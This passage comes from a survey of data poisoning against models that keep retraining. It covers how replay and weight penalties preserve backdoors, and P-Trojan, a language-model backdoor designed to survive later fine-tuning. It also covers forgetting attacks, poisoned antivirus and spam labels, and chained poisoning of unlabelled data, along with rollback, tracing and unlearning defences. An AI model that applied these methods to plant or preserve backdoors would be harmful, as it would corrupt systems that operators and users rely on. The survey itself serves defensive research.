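| n = 100 | 3.2% | 5.0% | 0.03% |
| n = 1,000 | 0.5% | 5.0% | 3.0% |
| All data kept | 0.05% | 1.7% | 1.6% |

A long memory protects well against a short attack but only delays the outcome of a persistent one, because the attacker's weight approaches 5% in every row. A long memory also slows the model's response to honest change. For example, the electricity model's error was almost twice as high with all the data as with recent data only. If an old pattern returns, the operator can sometimes avoid this tradeoff by bringing back a model trained on it earlier, but that doesn't help with a new pattern.

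The best reply to the third premise is that the attacker may supply only a small part of the data. In Kloft and Laskov's centroid detector, a small share limits the average shift however long the attack lasts. But this limit depends on the attacker's share of the training data, which selection can make much larger than their share of the stream. In one of Yang and colleagues' datasets, the month under test contains 6,212 files, and the operator examines the 500 most drifted. If an attacker supplied 250 of those 500, the attacker's files would make up 4% of the month's files but half of the new training examples.

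Keeping a trusted set of verified mail partly addresses the fourth premise, because the university can reject any new filter that blocks too much of that mail. This would expose a dictionary attack. But a set verified last spring contains no grant messages, so the university can't use it to tell whether this autumn's are genuine. It would have to keep verifying random samples of recent mail. If the suspicious kind makes up 2% of the mail, a sample of 150 messages has a 95% chance of including at least one. If it makes up 0.1%, the university needs about 3,000 messages for the same chance, and it has to check the sender as well as the text of each one.

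The fourth premise also limits what an attacker can send. A perfect imitation has to match something honest people might plausibly produce, and no honest sender writes messages containing 90,000 different words. Operators can often reject crude poison by examining only the incoming data. The remaining attacks, such as the grant messages, look like ordinary changes in the data.

Retraining doesn't make every model easier to damage than one trained once. A model trained once on poisoned data stays poisoned, whereas one that forgets old data can recover after the attack stops. The last column of the table shows this recovery for the data's weight, but the model's behaviour may take longer to recover, since backdoors can outlast the examples that created them. Wang and Chaudhuri also found a model harder to attack when the attack was judged on every version of the model than when it was judged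 only on the last.

When the correct labels really do change and the operator has no timely outside evidence about where new data come from, an attacker who can imitate a plausible change keeps some influence for as long as they keep supplying data. In simple averaging models, the attacker's share of the data within the memory window limits that influence, but it sets no general limit for neural networks.

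## How long poison lasts and whether it can be removed

Once an attack stops, ordinary retraining removes the poison's effect from the centroid detector, but a neural network may keep a backdoor because ordinary examples don't contain the trigger. Many operators also take steps to keep their models from forgetting, and those steps can preserve poison too.

### Why networks forget, and what prevents it

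A neural network that learns one task after another tends to forget the earlier ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The tasks share the same weights, so training on a new task overwrites values that an older one depended on. An operator could avoid this by retraining on everything collected so far, but that takes more computation as the data accumulates, and storage limits or privacy rules may prevent it. The field of continual learning looks for ways to reduce forgetting without full retraining. Its experiments usually divide the data stream into tasks, such as ten new classes of photographs at a time.

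The most common remedy for forgetting is replay, in which the learner keeps a small buffer of old examples and mixes some of them into each new batch. If the buffer holds 500 images and each training step replays 50, a poisoned image in the buffer returns about once every 10 steps. Without replay, the learner would have stopped seeing that image when the task it came from ended.

The other main remedy penalises changes to important weights. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a well-known method from 2017, trains on a new task by minimising

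L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

where L_new is the loss on the new data, θ*_i is the value of weight i after the old task, F_i estimates how strongly the old predictions depend on that weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. To see what this does to poison, take a single weight and suppose that the new data pull it towards a value b, adding a(θ − b)²/2 to the loss. The weight settles at

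(ab + λFθ*) / (a + λF).

If poison moved the weight from b to θ*, a fraction λF/(a + λF) of that shift survives. When λF is four times a, the fraction is 80%. If the new data contain no trigger, they may hardly affect the weights that respond to it. Then a is close to zero and almost all of the shift survives, even under a weak penalty.

A third remedy gives each task its own small network, called an expert, and freezes it when the task ends. In *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks*, Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out that freezing an expert also preserves any backdoor it has learned. They note that penalties and replay from a contaminated buffer carry the same risk.

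### Attacks that make a learner forget

Early attacks on continual learners tried to undo this protection. In *Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners through Adversarial Backdoor Attacks* (2020), Umer, Dawson and Polikar attacked EWC on handwritten digits. They put a trigger and a false label on as little as 1% of the training data for one task. Later, adding the trigger to test images from an earlier task made the network misclassify them, as if it had forgotten that task or remembered it wrongly. The attacker could control how much the network appeared to forget by choosing how many test images to alter. This is more a backdoor than true forgetting, because the network could still classify images without the trigger.

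Li and Ditzler's PACOL (2023) is an attack that causes forgetting on ordinary inputs, using poisoned examples that keep their correct labels. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak et al., 2025) compares earlier attacks and lists PACOL as requiring data from several tasks and access to the model. BrainWash, an attack from 2024, also requires access to the model but needs data from only one task.

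Pawlak and colleagues removed both requirements. Their attacker is one of several data suppliers, sees only the data for one task, and doesn't know when the operator will use it. The attacker blurs images but leaves their labels correct. In the "base" version, the attacker blurs every image in the task. In the "bait" version, the attacker blurs every image in half of the task's classes. The network can then use the blur to distinguish those classes from the others, so training puts less pressure on it to learn what the objects look like.

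The table shows the results of the bait attack on CIFAR-10, which was divided into five tasks of two classes each. The attacker blurred all the images of one class in the third task, poisoning 10% of the full training set. The figures are accuracy at the end of training, without and with poisoning.

| Training method | All classes | Classes learned earlier | Classes learned later |
|---|---|---|---|
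| All data at once | 93.1% → 83.8% | 93.4% → 93.8% | 92.4% → 92.7% |
| One task at a time, nothing stored | 60.5% → 46.0% | 62.3% → 43.8% | 63.9% → 50.2% |
| One task at a time, replaying from 2,000 stored images | 79.1% → 71.3% | 73.9% → 73.8% | 86.4% → 86.9% |

The method in the second row, learning without forgetting, penalises changes in the model's earlier predictions. The damage was much wider than with the other methods because this one trained on the blurred task alone. In the other two rows, the same training phase included clean images from other classes, and the damage stayed within the poisoned task. Replay protected the model here because the buffer held only clean images when the attack came. The researchers acknowledge that assuming a clean buffer is unrealistic, since an attacker might have poisoned an earlier task too.

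Raising the penalty's strength from 1 to 10 increased the accuracy lost to the attack from 3.1 to 7.1 points on earlier tasks, but reduced it from 12.6 to 7.4 points on later tasks. The loss on earlier tasks probably grew because a learner that retains more of its earlier knowledge has more of it to lose.

The bait attack needs nearly complete control of one task. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it reduced overall accuracy from 48.8% to 39.9% with a poison share of 5%. It was much less effective when the attacker left a fifth of the images in the affected classes clean, which lowered the share to 4%. Some learning methods also lost little accuracy, such as EWC, whose final accuracy fell only from 33.9% to 31.8%, although it was already low without the attack.

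Even so, the operator may not notice such an attack. If the operator tests the new model on held-out data from the same supplier, those images are blurred too, and accuracy on them looks reasonable. The poison can also make up all the data in one training phase, so a defence that assumes most of the current data are clean may fail.

### Forgetting without false data

An attacker can also cause forgetting by controlling which stored examples the learner replays. In *Amnesia*, Sharshar, Kummari and Guizani (2026) consider an insider who has only this control. The insider doesn't add or change any data, so the attack isn't data poisoning in the strict sense and has no poison share.

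The attack has to get past two checks. The number of replayed examples must stay the same, and the mix of classes must stay close to the mix in the buffer. Let p_c be the fraction of replayed examples that belong to class c, p_0 the normal mix, and u_c the insider's estimate of how much harm it does to replay more of that class. The insider solves

maximise Σ u_c p_c, subject to D(p, p_0) ≤ δ,

where D measures the difference between the two mixes. One version uses total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. With ten equally common classes and δ at 0.1, as in the experiments, the insider may stop replaying one class altogether and replay another twice as often. The harm estimates come from the model's recent losses, which a training system often logs anyway.

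With 500 stored images, this version reduced the accuracy of basic replay on CIFAR-10 from 50.4% to 25.1%. The accuracy of the best of the four replay methods tested there fell from 65.2% to 32.3%. On a harder 100-class subset of Tiny-ImageNet, the accuracy of basic replay fell from 17.0% to 6.5%. A second version, which uses another formula to measure the difference between the mixes, usually did slightly less damage and was harder to detect.

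It isn't clear that the class mix caused most of this damage. Sharshar and colleagues report that in many settings, 95% of batches used no more than about 5% of the permitted deviation. Each batch replays 50 images, so under total variation, moving even one image from one class to another would use 20% of the permitted deviation. The insider also chooses which images to replay within each class and favours those with high losses. This selection may explain much of the lost accuracy, and a check on class totals can't detect it. An operator who wants to rule out this attack therefore has to audit the individual selections as well as the totals.

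### When clean training weakens a backdoor

Clean updates sometimes remove a backdoor. In the fine-tuning tests described earlier, poison that came only at the start had almost no effect by the end. Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, found the same for simple backdoors and then designed P-Trojan, a backdoor meant to survive later fine-tuning. Their attacker plants the backdoor in a language model before publishing it and has no control over how users fine-tune it. The users' clean updates resemble those an operator would make, although the poison doesn't arrive through a data stream.

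The researchers planted the backdoors while training models to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. The model was meant to refuse to answer if a few chosen tokens followed the review. They then fine-tuned the models on clean reviews, and after that on mathematics and programming problems mixed with replayed clean reviews. The table gives the percentage of prompts containing the chosen tokens that still produced the refusal.

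| Model and trigger | At release | After clean reviews | After the other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fixed rare tokens | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, tokens chosen for immediate success | 100% | 4% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| LLaMA3.2-1B, fixed rare tokens | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| LLaMA3.2-1B, tokens chosen for immediate success | 100% | 77% | 29% |
| LLaMA3.2-1B, P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 100% |

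In a smaller model with 0.5 billion parameters, clean reviews reduced the fixed trigger's success only from 100% to 70%. P-Trojan ended at 99%.

P-Trojan uses the same gradient approximation as the accumulative attack. Clean training weakens the backdoor if the gradients of the clean and backdoor losses point in opposite directions, and strengthens it if they point in similar directions. The attacker therefore tries many combinations of trigger tokens, keeps the one that makes the gradients most similar, and plants the backdoor by ordinary fine-tuning.

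In the smallest model, the cosine similarity of the gradients (1 means the same direction, −1 the opposite) was 0.60 for P-Trojan and 0.20 for the fixed trigger. This only partly fits the explanation, because under the approximation even a similarity of 0.20 should strengthen the backdoor slightly, yet the fixed trigger's backdoor got weaker. However, the approximation describes one small step, and the similarity may change over thousands of steps.

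Replay helped preserve the backdoor even though the replayed reviews were clean. When the researchers fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter model on the mathematics and programming problems without replay, P-Trojan's success fell to 67% and accuracy on reviews fell to 81%. With replay, success was 100% and accuracy was 88%. Freezing part of the network also kept P-Trojan's success at 100%, but the model then solved only 9.8% of the programming problems, compared with about 46% under the other methods.

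P-Trojan reduced the model's performance in ordinary use. After all the fine-tuning, the model with P-Trojan solved 41% of the mathematics problems, compared with 59% for a model without a backdoor and about 55% for models with simpler backdoors. An operator with a clean model for comparison might notice the gap. The tests covered only models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, which are very small by current standards.

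### A backdoor that lasts through dozens of tasks

*BadGCL* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested persistence over a much longer sequence of tasks. Its learners classify the nodes of a graph, which are linked records such as research papers that cite one another, using each node's neighbours as evidence. The trigger is a small cluster of extra nodes attached to the node being classified. The attacker has unusually strong access and can change the loss function, the weights and a small part of the data while the learner trains on the first task. The attacker then leaves, and the learner trains on another 19 to 34 clean tasks, depending on the dataset.

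BadGCL also aligns the backdoor's gradient with the clean one, and it adds a second, graph-specific goal of keeping the trigger's effect steady as information passes from node to node. In the harder tests, where the learner had to choose among all the classes it had seen, BadGCL still succeeded on 95% to 99.9% of triggered inputs at the end. A version of P-Trojan adapted to graphs succeeded on 58% to 68%, and eight older graph backdoors succeeded on 3% to 7%.

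On one dataset of research papers, average final accuracy was 78% both without poison and with BadGCL, but only 14% to 19% with the older backdoors. The models that forgot the older backdoors had also lost most of what they had learned from clean data, so the comparison doesn't show that a model that stayed accurate would forget them.

In an easier set of tests, the learner knew which task each input came from and chose between only two classes. The older backdoors succeeded about 47% to 69% of the time, but these rates are hard to interpret because random guessing would produce the attacker's class about half the time.

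The most effective of five existing defences reduced the success rate of BadGCL's backdoor from 98.7% to 89.4% on that dataset and lowered accuracy on clean inputs by 9 points. Returning to the first task later in the stream raised the success rate again, which fits the finding that replay helped P-Trojan.

Other results vary widely with the learner. Lin and colleagues put a small share of backdoored images into the tasks of several standard continual learners. With the replay method ER-ACE, a backdoor using a simple BadNets trigger had a final success rate of 52% on CIFAR-10 but less than 1% on CIFAR-100. With DER, another replay method, the rate was 13% on CIFAR-10 and 45% on CIFAR-100. The Latent Task Backdoor, which is designed to persist, succeeded between 9% and 68% of the time across four learners and three datasets. Each figure comes from a single run, so the exact values are uncertain,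 but they don't support a general rule that continual learners either keep or lose backdoors.

An attack success rate near zero doesn't prove that the poison is gone. In Sanderson and colleagues' two-stage attack, first-stage poison that seemed to have lost its effect still made the second stage easier to poison.

### Going back to an earlier version

The simplest deliberate remedy is to restore a version of the model from before the attack. This removes all the poison's effects on the weights, provided that the operator kept such a version and knows when the attack began. Knowing when it began is harder. In the Boiling Frog and accumulative attacks, for example, the last version that seemed to work had already been trained on poisoned data.

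Restoring an earlier model doesn't remove the poison from the archive. If a university goes back to last month's spam filter and then retrains it on the stored mail, the poisoned messages will corrupt it again. The operator must also remove or quarantine the data that arrived after the restored model's date, and check any replay buffer for poison.

Pawlak and colleagues propose routine rollback. The operator saves the model's weights before training on each task and restores them if the training changed the model suspiciously. To check for this, the operator runs the task's images through the old and new models, measures how much their average internal activity differs at each layer, and keeps a running total across layers. The total tends to rise more steeply after a poisoned task. The operator sets the alarm threshold by taking the same measurement on an early task that they assume is clean.

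With the simplest threshold, the test caught 80% of the base attacks and 60% of the bait attacks, and wrongly flagged about 2% of clean tasks. The researchers describe their test collection as 8% poisoned, but the accuracy figures fit 20 poisoned tasks out of 65, or 31%. The test's practical results depend on the share of tasks that are poisoned. If 8% of 1,000 tasks were bait attacks, the test would catch 48, miss 32 and discard about 20 clean tasks. A learner that skips a task also doesn't learn the classes in it.

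Lin and colleagues try to avoid discarding whole tasks. Before training a new expert, their method uses a fixed, pretrained network to extract features from each image, and divides the images of each class into two clusters. It treats the tighter cluster as suspicious, because images with the same trigger may have similar features, whereas clean images vary more. If the two clusters are similar in size and the class isn't unusually large, it keeps the whole class. The method then relabels the suspicious images and puts those that seem reliable back into the training set.

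The proof that the clusters separate clean images from poisoned ones assumes that the two kinds are already far enough apart in the network's features. Attackers who use feature collision try to break that kind of assumption. The rule can also mark clean images as suspicious when an unpoisoned class contains a tight group, which may even be the majority of the class.

### Tracing the poison and training without it

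If the operator can identify every poisoned example, they can delete those examples and train a new model from scratch. SpamBayes doesn't need retraining because the filter depends only on counts. Subtracting the 101 messages of the earlier example from those counts returns the rare word's score from 0.95 to 0, as if the messages had never arrived. Poisoned examples can't be subtracted from a neural network in the same way, because each one changed the weights that all later training steps built on. Retraining is the reliable method, but it can take a lot of computation, and an operator who deleted old data for privacy or to save space no longer has the clean data to train on.

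Finding all the poison is also difficult. The number of poisoned examples needed to backdoor a language model can be roughly the same regardless of the training set's size, so deleting 90% of the poison may leave enough to preserve the backdoor.

In *Poison Forensics* (2022), Shan and colleagues trace an observed failure, such as one image misclassified in the way an attacker would want, back to the training examples responsible. Their method groups the training examples by their effect on the model's parameters, estimates what would happen without each group, rules out the groups on which the failure doesn't depend, and repeats this on the rest. They tested it on image and malware classifiers, against both backdoors and clean-label attacks. This kind of tracing can make deletion much more selective than rolling back to an earlier date. But it needs the stored training data, and it can begin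 only after someone has noticed a failure and suspected an attack.

Machine unlearning aims to make an existing model behave as if it had never seen certain examples, without retraining it from scratch. Developers often want it for deletion requests. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), Pawelczyk and colleagues tested whether it could also remove poison from image classifiers and language models. The practical methods of the time failed against several types of poisoning, including indiscriminate and targeted attacks, even with a fairly large computing budget.

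That result is particularly discouraging because the methods were given the examples to remove, while a real operator would have to find them first. Better methods may still exist, but an operator shouldn't assume that a method that removes the influence of ordinary examples will also remove poison.

An operator who can't repair a model can try to block prompts that contain the trigger instead. Cui and colleagues ran an existing detector on a model with P-Trojan's backdoor, and it flagged 99% of triggered prompts along with 10% of harmless ones. If 10 out of 10,000 prompts contained the trigger, the detector would block nearly all 10, but also about 1,000 harmless prompts.

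### When the poisoned model has labelled later data

All these methods are harder to apply if the poisoned model helped produce its successors' training data, for example by generating pseudo-labels or deciding which inputs to keep. The operator may then delete everything the attacker sent and still train on data that the attack affected.

The centroid detector gives a simple example. Suppose, as before, that honest values are spread evenly between −r and r, and that an attacker has moved the centre from 0 to r. The detector now accepts only the honest values between 0 and r. The operator then deletes every attack point and trains a new detector on the honest points that the shifted one accepted. Their mean is r/2, so half the shift remains even though all the training data are now honest.

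If only honest data arrived from then on, this detector would recover fairly soon, because each full retraining on newly accepted points would halve the remaining shift. A classifier that trains on its own labels, as the weekly spam filter may do, might not recover at all, because each round's mistakes become labels for the next.

The same problem can affect defences. Lin and colleagues' method relabels each suspicious image using the most confident expert's prediction. If an earlier expert already contains a backdoor, it could confidently assign the attacker's target label to an image with the trigger. Comparing the image with that expert's own representation of the class may not reveal the error.

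Tracing and unlearning both compare the model with one trained on the same stored data minus the attacker's examples. Without the attack, however, the rest of the stored data would also have been different, because an unpoisoned model would have labelled some examples differently and kept others that the poisoned one rejected. Even a perfect unlearning method, given a complete list of the attacker's examples, would not correct those labels or restore the rejected examples.

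If a poisoned model has labelled or selected training data for later models, the operator needs a record of which version handled each example to undo the effects. They can then go back to the last clean version, discard every label that later versions assigned, and label those examples again with the clean version or by hand. The later models need retraining in order, since each one may have labelled data for the next. If the system deleted the inputs it rejected, the operator has to collect new ones.

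## Labels inferred from cheap signals, and how they are attacked

Pseudo-labels are one of several cheap signals that operators use in place of careful annotation. Each kind of weak label gives outsiders a different way to influence what the next model learns, and some of these ways require no false labels.

### Why fast retraining needs weak labels

An analyst may need hours or even days to study one suspicious file (Joyce, Everett and colleagues, *ClarAVy*, 2025). Antivirus laboratories were already receiving tens of thousands of samples a day in 2010 (ESET, *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts*, WeLiveSecurity, 2010). If each file took four hours, 20,000 files would occupy 10,000 analysts for an eight-hour day.

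Spam filters have less time still. Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, in *The War Against Spam*, an early account of Google's work on Gmail, describe campaigns whose source and content can change every hour. An operator who waits a week for careful labels may learn to recognise a campaign after it has ended. Operators who retrain quickly therefore rely on signals like these:

| Weak label | Example | How an outsider can influence it |
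|---|---|---|
| Written rule | Any message that mentions a prize is spam | Write messages that match the rule or narrowly avoid it |
| Crowd vote | Five paid strangers judge each post | Join the crowd under several names |
| User report or click | A user presses "not spam" | Report falsely, or own accounts that never report anything |
| Another vendor's verdict | Twelve antivirus products flag a file | Fool a product that the others copy |
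| Pseudo-label | The current model is 97% sure that a photograph shows a bird | Send unlabelled images that lead the model to a wrong guess |
| Language-model label | A chatbot judges whether a review is positive | Write text that the chatbot misjudges, including hidden instructions |

### How several noisy votes become one label

Operators often combine weak signals in the hope that their mistakes will cancel out. *A Survey on Programmatic Weak Supervision* (Zhang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) reviews the standard way of doing this. The operator turns each signal into a labelling function, a short program that takes an input and either votes for a label or abstains. Running m labelling functions on n inputs gives an n × m table of votes, L. A label model then turns each row into one training label or a probability for each possible label, and the operator trains the final classifier on the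 result.

The simplest label model takes a majority vote. Others estimate how reliable each voter is, even though nobody knows the true labels. They choose the parameters θ that make the observed votes most probable:

maximise Σ_Y P(L, Y; θ)

where the sum runs over the possible true labels Y. This can work because reliable voters agree with each other more often than unreliable ones do, as long as their errors are independent. To see how, suppose there are two equally common labels, coded +1 and −1, and voter i is right with probability p_i whichever label is true. Let a_i = 2p_i − 1. If the errors are independent, the average product of two voters' votes is E_ij = a_i a_j, and therefore

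a_1² = E_12 E_13 / E_23.

Everything on the right can be calculated from the votes alone.

Suppose five services judge whether files are malicious. Services A, B and C copy one source, which is right 80% of the time. D and E do their own analysis, and each is right 85% of the time. A, B and C always outvote the other two, so the majority label is right only 80% of the time, which is worse than using D's label alone.

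Estimating reliability makes matters worse. The three copies always agree, so the formula gives a value of 1 for each and the label model treats them as never wrong. If it then compares D with two of the copies, it estimates D's accuracy at 71% instead of 85%, because D appears wrong when it is right and the source is wrong.

Even the correct accuracies don't help if the label model still assumes independence. Suppose the three copies vote "malicious" while D and E vote "harmless". The source's accuracy gives odds of 4 to 1, which the model counts three times to get 64 to 1 for "malicious". D and E together give 32 to 1 for "harmless", so the model favours "malicious" by 2 to 1. Counting the source once would give odds of 8 to 1 in favour of "harmless".

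| | Five separate votes | Copies counted as one vote |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label is right, no attack | 80% | 93% |
| False label wins if an attacker controls the source | 100% | 28% |

Zhang and colleagues report that accounting for such dependencies is critical for estimating the true labels, but some label models ignore them. An operator can specify the dependencies by hand, estimate them from the votes, or find them by analysing the labelling functions' code. The last method doesn't work for an outside company's product if the operator can't see its code.

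### Copied malware verdicts

Copying on this scale is common among antivirus products. Some companies license another's engine, and some own several products. In the dataset behind *MalDICT* (2023), 11 products used the BitDefender engine to some extent. Joyce and colleagues therefore count related products that give a file the same name as a single vote. They identify related products from public information about ownership and licensing. Their tool also estimates how often each product confuses one malware family with another. It was 8 and 12 percentage points more accurate than the previous leading tool on two test collections, though several other improvements contributed. Joyce and colleagues acknowledge that other causes of agreement are poorly understood. For example, *A Large Scale Study and Classification of VirusTotal Reports* (2022) found that some URL scanners consistently followed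 others after a delay, which may indicate copying.

Researchers often get these verdicts from VirusTotal, which scans each file with products from more than 70 vendors. *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, by Zhu, Shi and colleagues, reviews 115 papers that used the service. In 50 of them, one product's verdict was enough to label a file malicious. Zhu and colleagues also rescanned 14,423 files daily for more than a year and found groups of products whose verdicts were so strongly correlated that researchers shouldn't treat them as independent.

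*On the way to better testing*, a post on antivirus company Kaspersky's own blog, Securelist, describes two tests of how far a false verdict could spread. In the first, a German computer magazine created a clean file, asked Kaspersky to flag it as malicious, and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners flagged it. Kaspersky ran the second test for a press event in early 2010. It created 20 clean files, added false detections for ten of them, and uploaded all 20 repeatedly. After ten days, up to 14 other companies flagged the files that Kaspersky had marked.

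Kaspersky conceded that some of these verdicts probably came from the other products' own rules for detecting suspicious files. ESET objected on WeLiveSecurity that several vendors had flagged only one or two of the files, and that one had called them suspicious rather than malicious. Neither company reported how many vendors flagged the ten unmarked files, a comparison needed to distinguish copied verdicts from ordinary false alarms. ESET also cited a press report that at least two products later flagged a trivial program built with the same compiler settings. If the experiment caused this, the false verdicts had spread from the ten marked files to other harmless software.

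The two companies later agreed in Securelist's *Cascading false positives* that the spread of false verdicts between vendors was a major problem. Dr.Web, a Russian rival, ran a similar test without planting any verdicts. Its chief executive told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that at first seven products flagged its slightly modified clean files, and a week later half of all products did.

In 2015 Reuters cited anonymous former employees who said that Kaspersky had gone on to attack rivals by tricking their products into flagging good files. The claim is unproven. The company's founder denied it, and Kaspersky (2015) described the VirusTotal test as a one-time experiment. None of these accounts measures how the copied verdicts affected a classifier trained on them. But they show that a high vote threshold gives less protection than it seems to, since a researcher who required ten votes would still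 have labelled at least one of Kaspersky's clean files malicious.

Counting related vendors as one wouldn't stop an attacker who relies on correct verdicts. Severi and colleagues published such an attack on malware classifiers in 2021. Like Yang and colleagues' later attack on drift detectors, it plants a trigger in harmless files so that a classifier trained on them will accept malware containing the same trigger. The attacker submits the files to a crowdsourced threat feed, where antivirus products correctly label them harmless. Severi and colleagues designed the trigger using methods for explaining a classifier's decisions, which show the features that most favour a "harmless" verdict. The attack worked in laboratory tests on Windows programs, PDF files and Android apps.

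### Random errors and chosen errors

The damage that an attacker can do through weak labels depends on which labels are wrong. The error rate, the fraction of labels that a careful annotator would change, is therefore a poor guide to that damage, though operators often judge weak labels by it.

Suppose a spam filter is trained on 10,000 messages, 100 each of 100 kinds, such as bank alerts, newsletters and fake prize notices. The filter can tell the kinds apart and gives each kind the label that most of its examples have. Suppose also that 200 of the labels, or 2%, are wrong.

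If the errors are random, each kind has about two, and the filter still classifies all 100 kinds correctly. Even at a random error rate of 30%, the chance that any kind ends up with mostly wrong labels is less than 1 in 1,000.

An attacker who chooses the errors needs 51 of them to change the label of one kind of message. With 200, they can change three kinds. The filter then misclassifies 3% of the mail, and if bank alerts are one of those kinds, it blocks all of them. A kind with only ten training messages would take six errors.

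An auditor who checks a random sample of labels would find an error rate of about 2% in both cases. To tell them apart, the auditor has to check each kind of input separately, since 51% of the labels are wrong in the kinds the attacker chose. Real classifiers don't divide inputs into such neat groups, so the contrast is usually less extreme. Weak labels can also produce concentrated errors without an attacker. For example, a bad rule mislabels every message it matches, and anyone who knows the rule can send more of those messages.

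### False reports, and reports that never come

Google's early system for Gmail learned largely from users who pressed "Report Spam" or "Not Spam", but Taylor and colleagues note that many users rarely or never did so. Mail that nobody reports looks like mail that the filter classified correctly, so if fewer than half of the recipients report a new kind of spam, most copies could enter training as legitimate mail. Legitimate mail misclassified as spam is even harder to correct, because few people check their spam folder. Google used several rules of thumb to choose training examples that avoided these errors.

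A spammer could exploit the missing reports without making any false ones. Suppose 500 people receive a message and 300 of them report it. If the operator treats the other 200 copies as legitimate, 60% of the copies are still labelled "spam". If the spammer then sends the same message to 200 accounts of their own and doesn't report it, 300 copies are labelled "spam" and 400 are labelled "ham". Taylor and colleagues write that spammers were already creating thousands of accounts automatically, though they did so to send spam.

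Some spammers submit false reports themselves. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) gives Google's account of at least four large-scale attempts, between late November 2017 and early 2018, to shift Gmail's filter in the attackers' favour by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". These may be the Gmail attacks that Vassilev and colleagues describe as involving millions of emails. Bursztein's account is good evidence that organised groups try this, but it doesn't show how well it works because it gives no figures for how much the filter changed.

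False reports can also harm legitimate content. In 2017, users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to lower the ranking of CNN's app. Bursztein also found people on black markets discussing how to use Google's reporting systems against a competitor. He advises operators never to let reports lead directly to a penalty. He also recommends testing each new classifier on a trusted set, comparing its output with the previous classifier's on the same traffic, and limiting how many examples any one user can contribute.

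### Poisoning data that nobody has labelled

In semi-supervised learning, an operator carefully labels a few examples and uses the model to predict the labels of many more. *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Carlini, 2021) showed that an attacker can control the outcome by changing only the unlabelled examples.

The three best methods of the time, MixMatch, UDA and FixMatch, work similarly. The model first learns the labelled examples, then predicts labels for the unlabelled ones and trains on those predictions as its confidence in them grows. UDA, for example, uses a prediction only once the model is 95% confident in it. Labels therefore spread from the labelled examples to similar ones, and from those to others.

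The attacker chooses a target image x* and an image x′ that the operator has correctly labelled with the class the attacker wants. They then add a series of blends of the two to the unlabelled data:

x_α = (1 − α)x′ + αx*, with α going from 0 to 1.

Suppose the target is a truck and the attacker wants the model to classify it as a bird. The first image in the series is the labelled bird, so the model soon classifies it correctly. The next image is almost identical, so the model labels it "bird" too and trains on that label, which makes "bird" more likely for the image after it. In one run Carlini recorded, the model learned the first image after about ten passes through the data and was classifying the target as a bird by the 80th.

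Adding only the target wouldn't work, because the model would probably guess its label correctly. The attack also fails if two neighbouring images in the series differ too much for the model to give them the same label. Carlini tried 11 ways of spacing the images, and the best one put three times as many near the labelled image as near the target.

He tested the attack on CIFAR-10, on photographs of house numbers, and on STL-10, a dataset designed for semi-supervised learning. The table shows how often the model gave the target the attacker's label. Each figure combines 24 attempts, or 16 for UDA.

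| Method | Poison share 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixMatch | 54% | 71% | 83% |
| UDA | 63% | 75% | 88% |
| FixMatch | 83% | 96% | 100% |
| All attempts | 67% | 81% | 91% |

The models' accuracy on other images stayed normal. The poison shares are fractions of the unlabelled data, so even a small share can outnumber the labelled images. On CIFAR-10, a share of 0.1% is 50 images, while the operator had labelled only 40. Earlier attackers who used correctly labelled poison against ordinary training had to alter about 1% of the data for the same result.

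The attack's success rate varied a lot with the images. In a larger test with shorter training, Carlini tried every combination of 40 starting images and 40 targets, and 51% of the attacks succeeded. The rate ranged from 85% for some desired labels, such as "bird", to 25% for "horse". He couldn't explain why some images were easier to attack.

More accurate methods were easier to poison. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10, more than 80% of attacks on the three leading methods succeeded, while attacks on four older methods with an accuracy of about 60% rarely did. Carlini then made the leading methods less accurate by training smaller models for less time, and the attack succeeded less often. He suggests that better methods learn more from unlabelled data, including the poisoned part.

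This comparison is between methods, and not every improvement in accuracy makes a model more vulnerable. Carefully labelling more data improves accuracy and can also make the attack harder. When Carlini raised the number of labelled CIFAR-10 images from 40 to 4,000, the number of successful attacks out of eight fell from five to one against MixMatch but stayed at seven against FixMatch.

The test most like a retraining loop started with a model that had already learned from half of the unlabelled data. The attacker knew this model's weights and put poison into the second half, altering 0.1% of the unlabelled data. The attacker could look for a starting image that was close to the target and that the model already misclassified, so the false label had a shorter distance to spread. The attack succeeded in eight of ten attempts. Attackers without access to any labelled image succeeded about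 half the time, and only when poison made up 1% of the data.

Having people label everything would prevent the attack but also remove the reason for using unlabelled data. Carlini's main defence instead looks for examples whose labels spread in a chain. After each pass through the data, the operator records how the model's prediction for every unlabelled example has changed. For examples u and v, let μ_u be the list of changes for u, and μ_v the list for v starting one pass later. The operator computes

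influence(u, v) = ‖μ_u − μ_v‖².

A low value means that v's prediction keeps changing as u's did one pass earlier. Predictions for ordinary examples depend on many other examples, whereas those for poisoned ones depend mostly on their neighbours in the series. Averaged over each example's five closest matches, the measure was about 0.02 for clean images in a typical run and below 0.0002 for every poisoned one. The defence found all the poisoned images whether or not the attack had worked, and it wrongly flagged clean images only when the attack had failed, at a rate of about 0.1%.

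The operator has to train the model twice, once to find the poison and again without it. The clean images that came closest to being flagged were near-duplicates of each other, which an operator can delete from CIFAR-10 with little harm. Deleting near-duplicates may do more harm in a mail stream, where newsletters and receipts arrive in thousands of similar copies. Carlini expected later attacks to defeat this defence, because he had tested it only against attacks that weren't designed to avoid it.

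### Models that adapt while in use

Some models learn from unlabelled inputs while serving users, which is called test-time adaptation. For example, an image classifier might adjust to fog or a new camera using the images people have just sent it. This makes evasion and poisoning harder to distinguish, because the same input both receives a prediction and changes the model.

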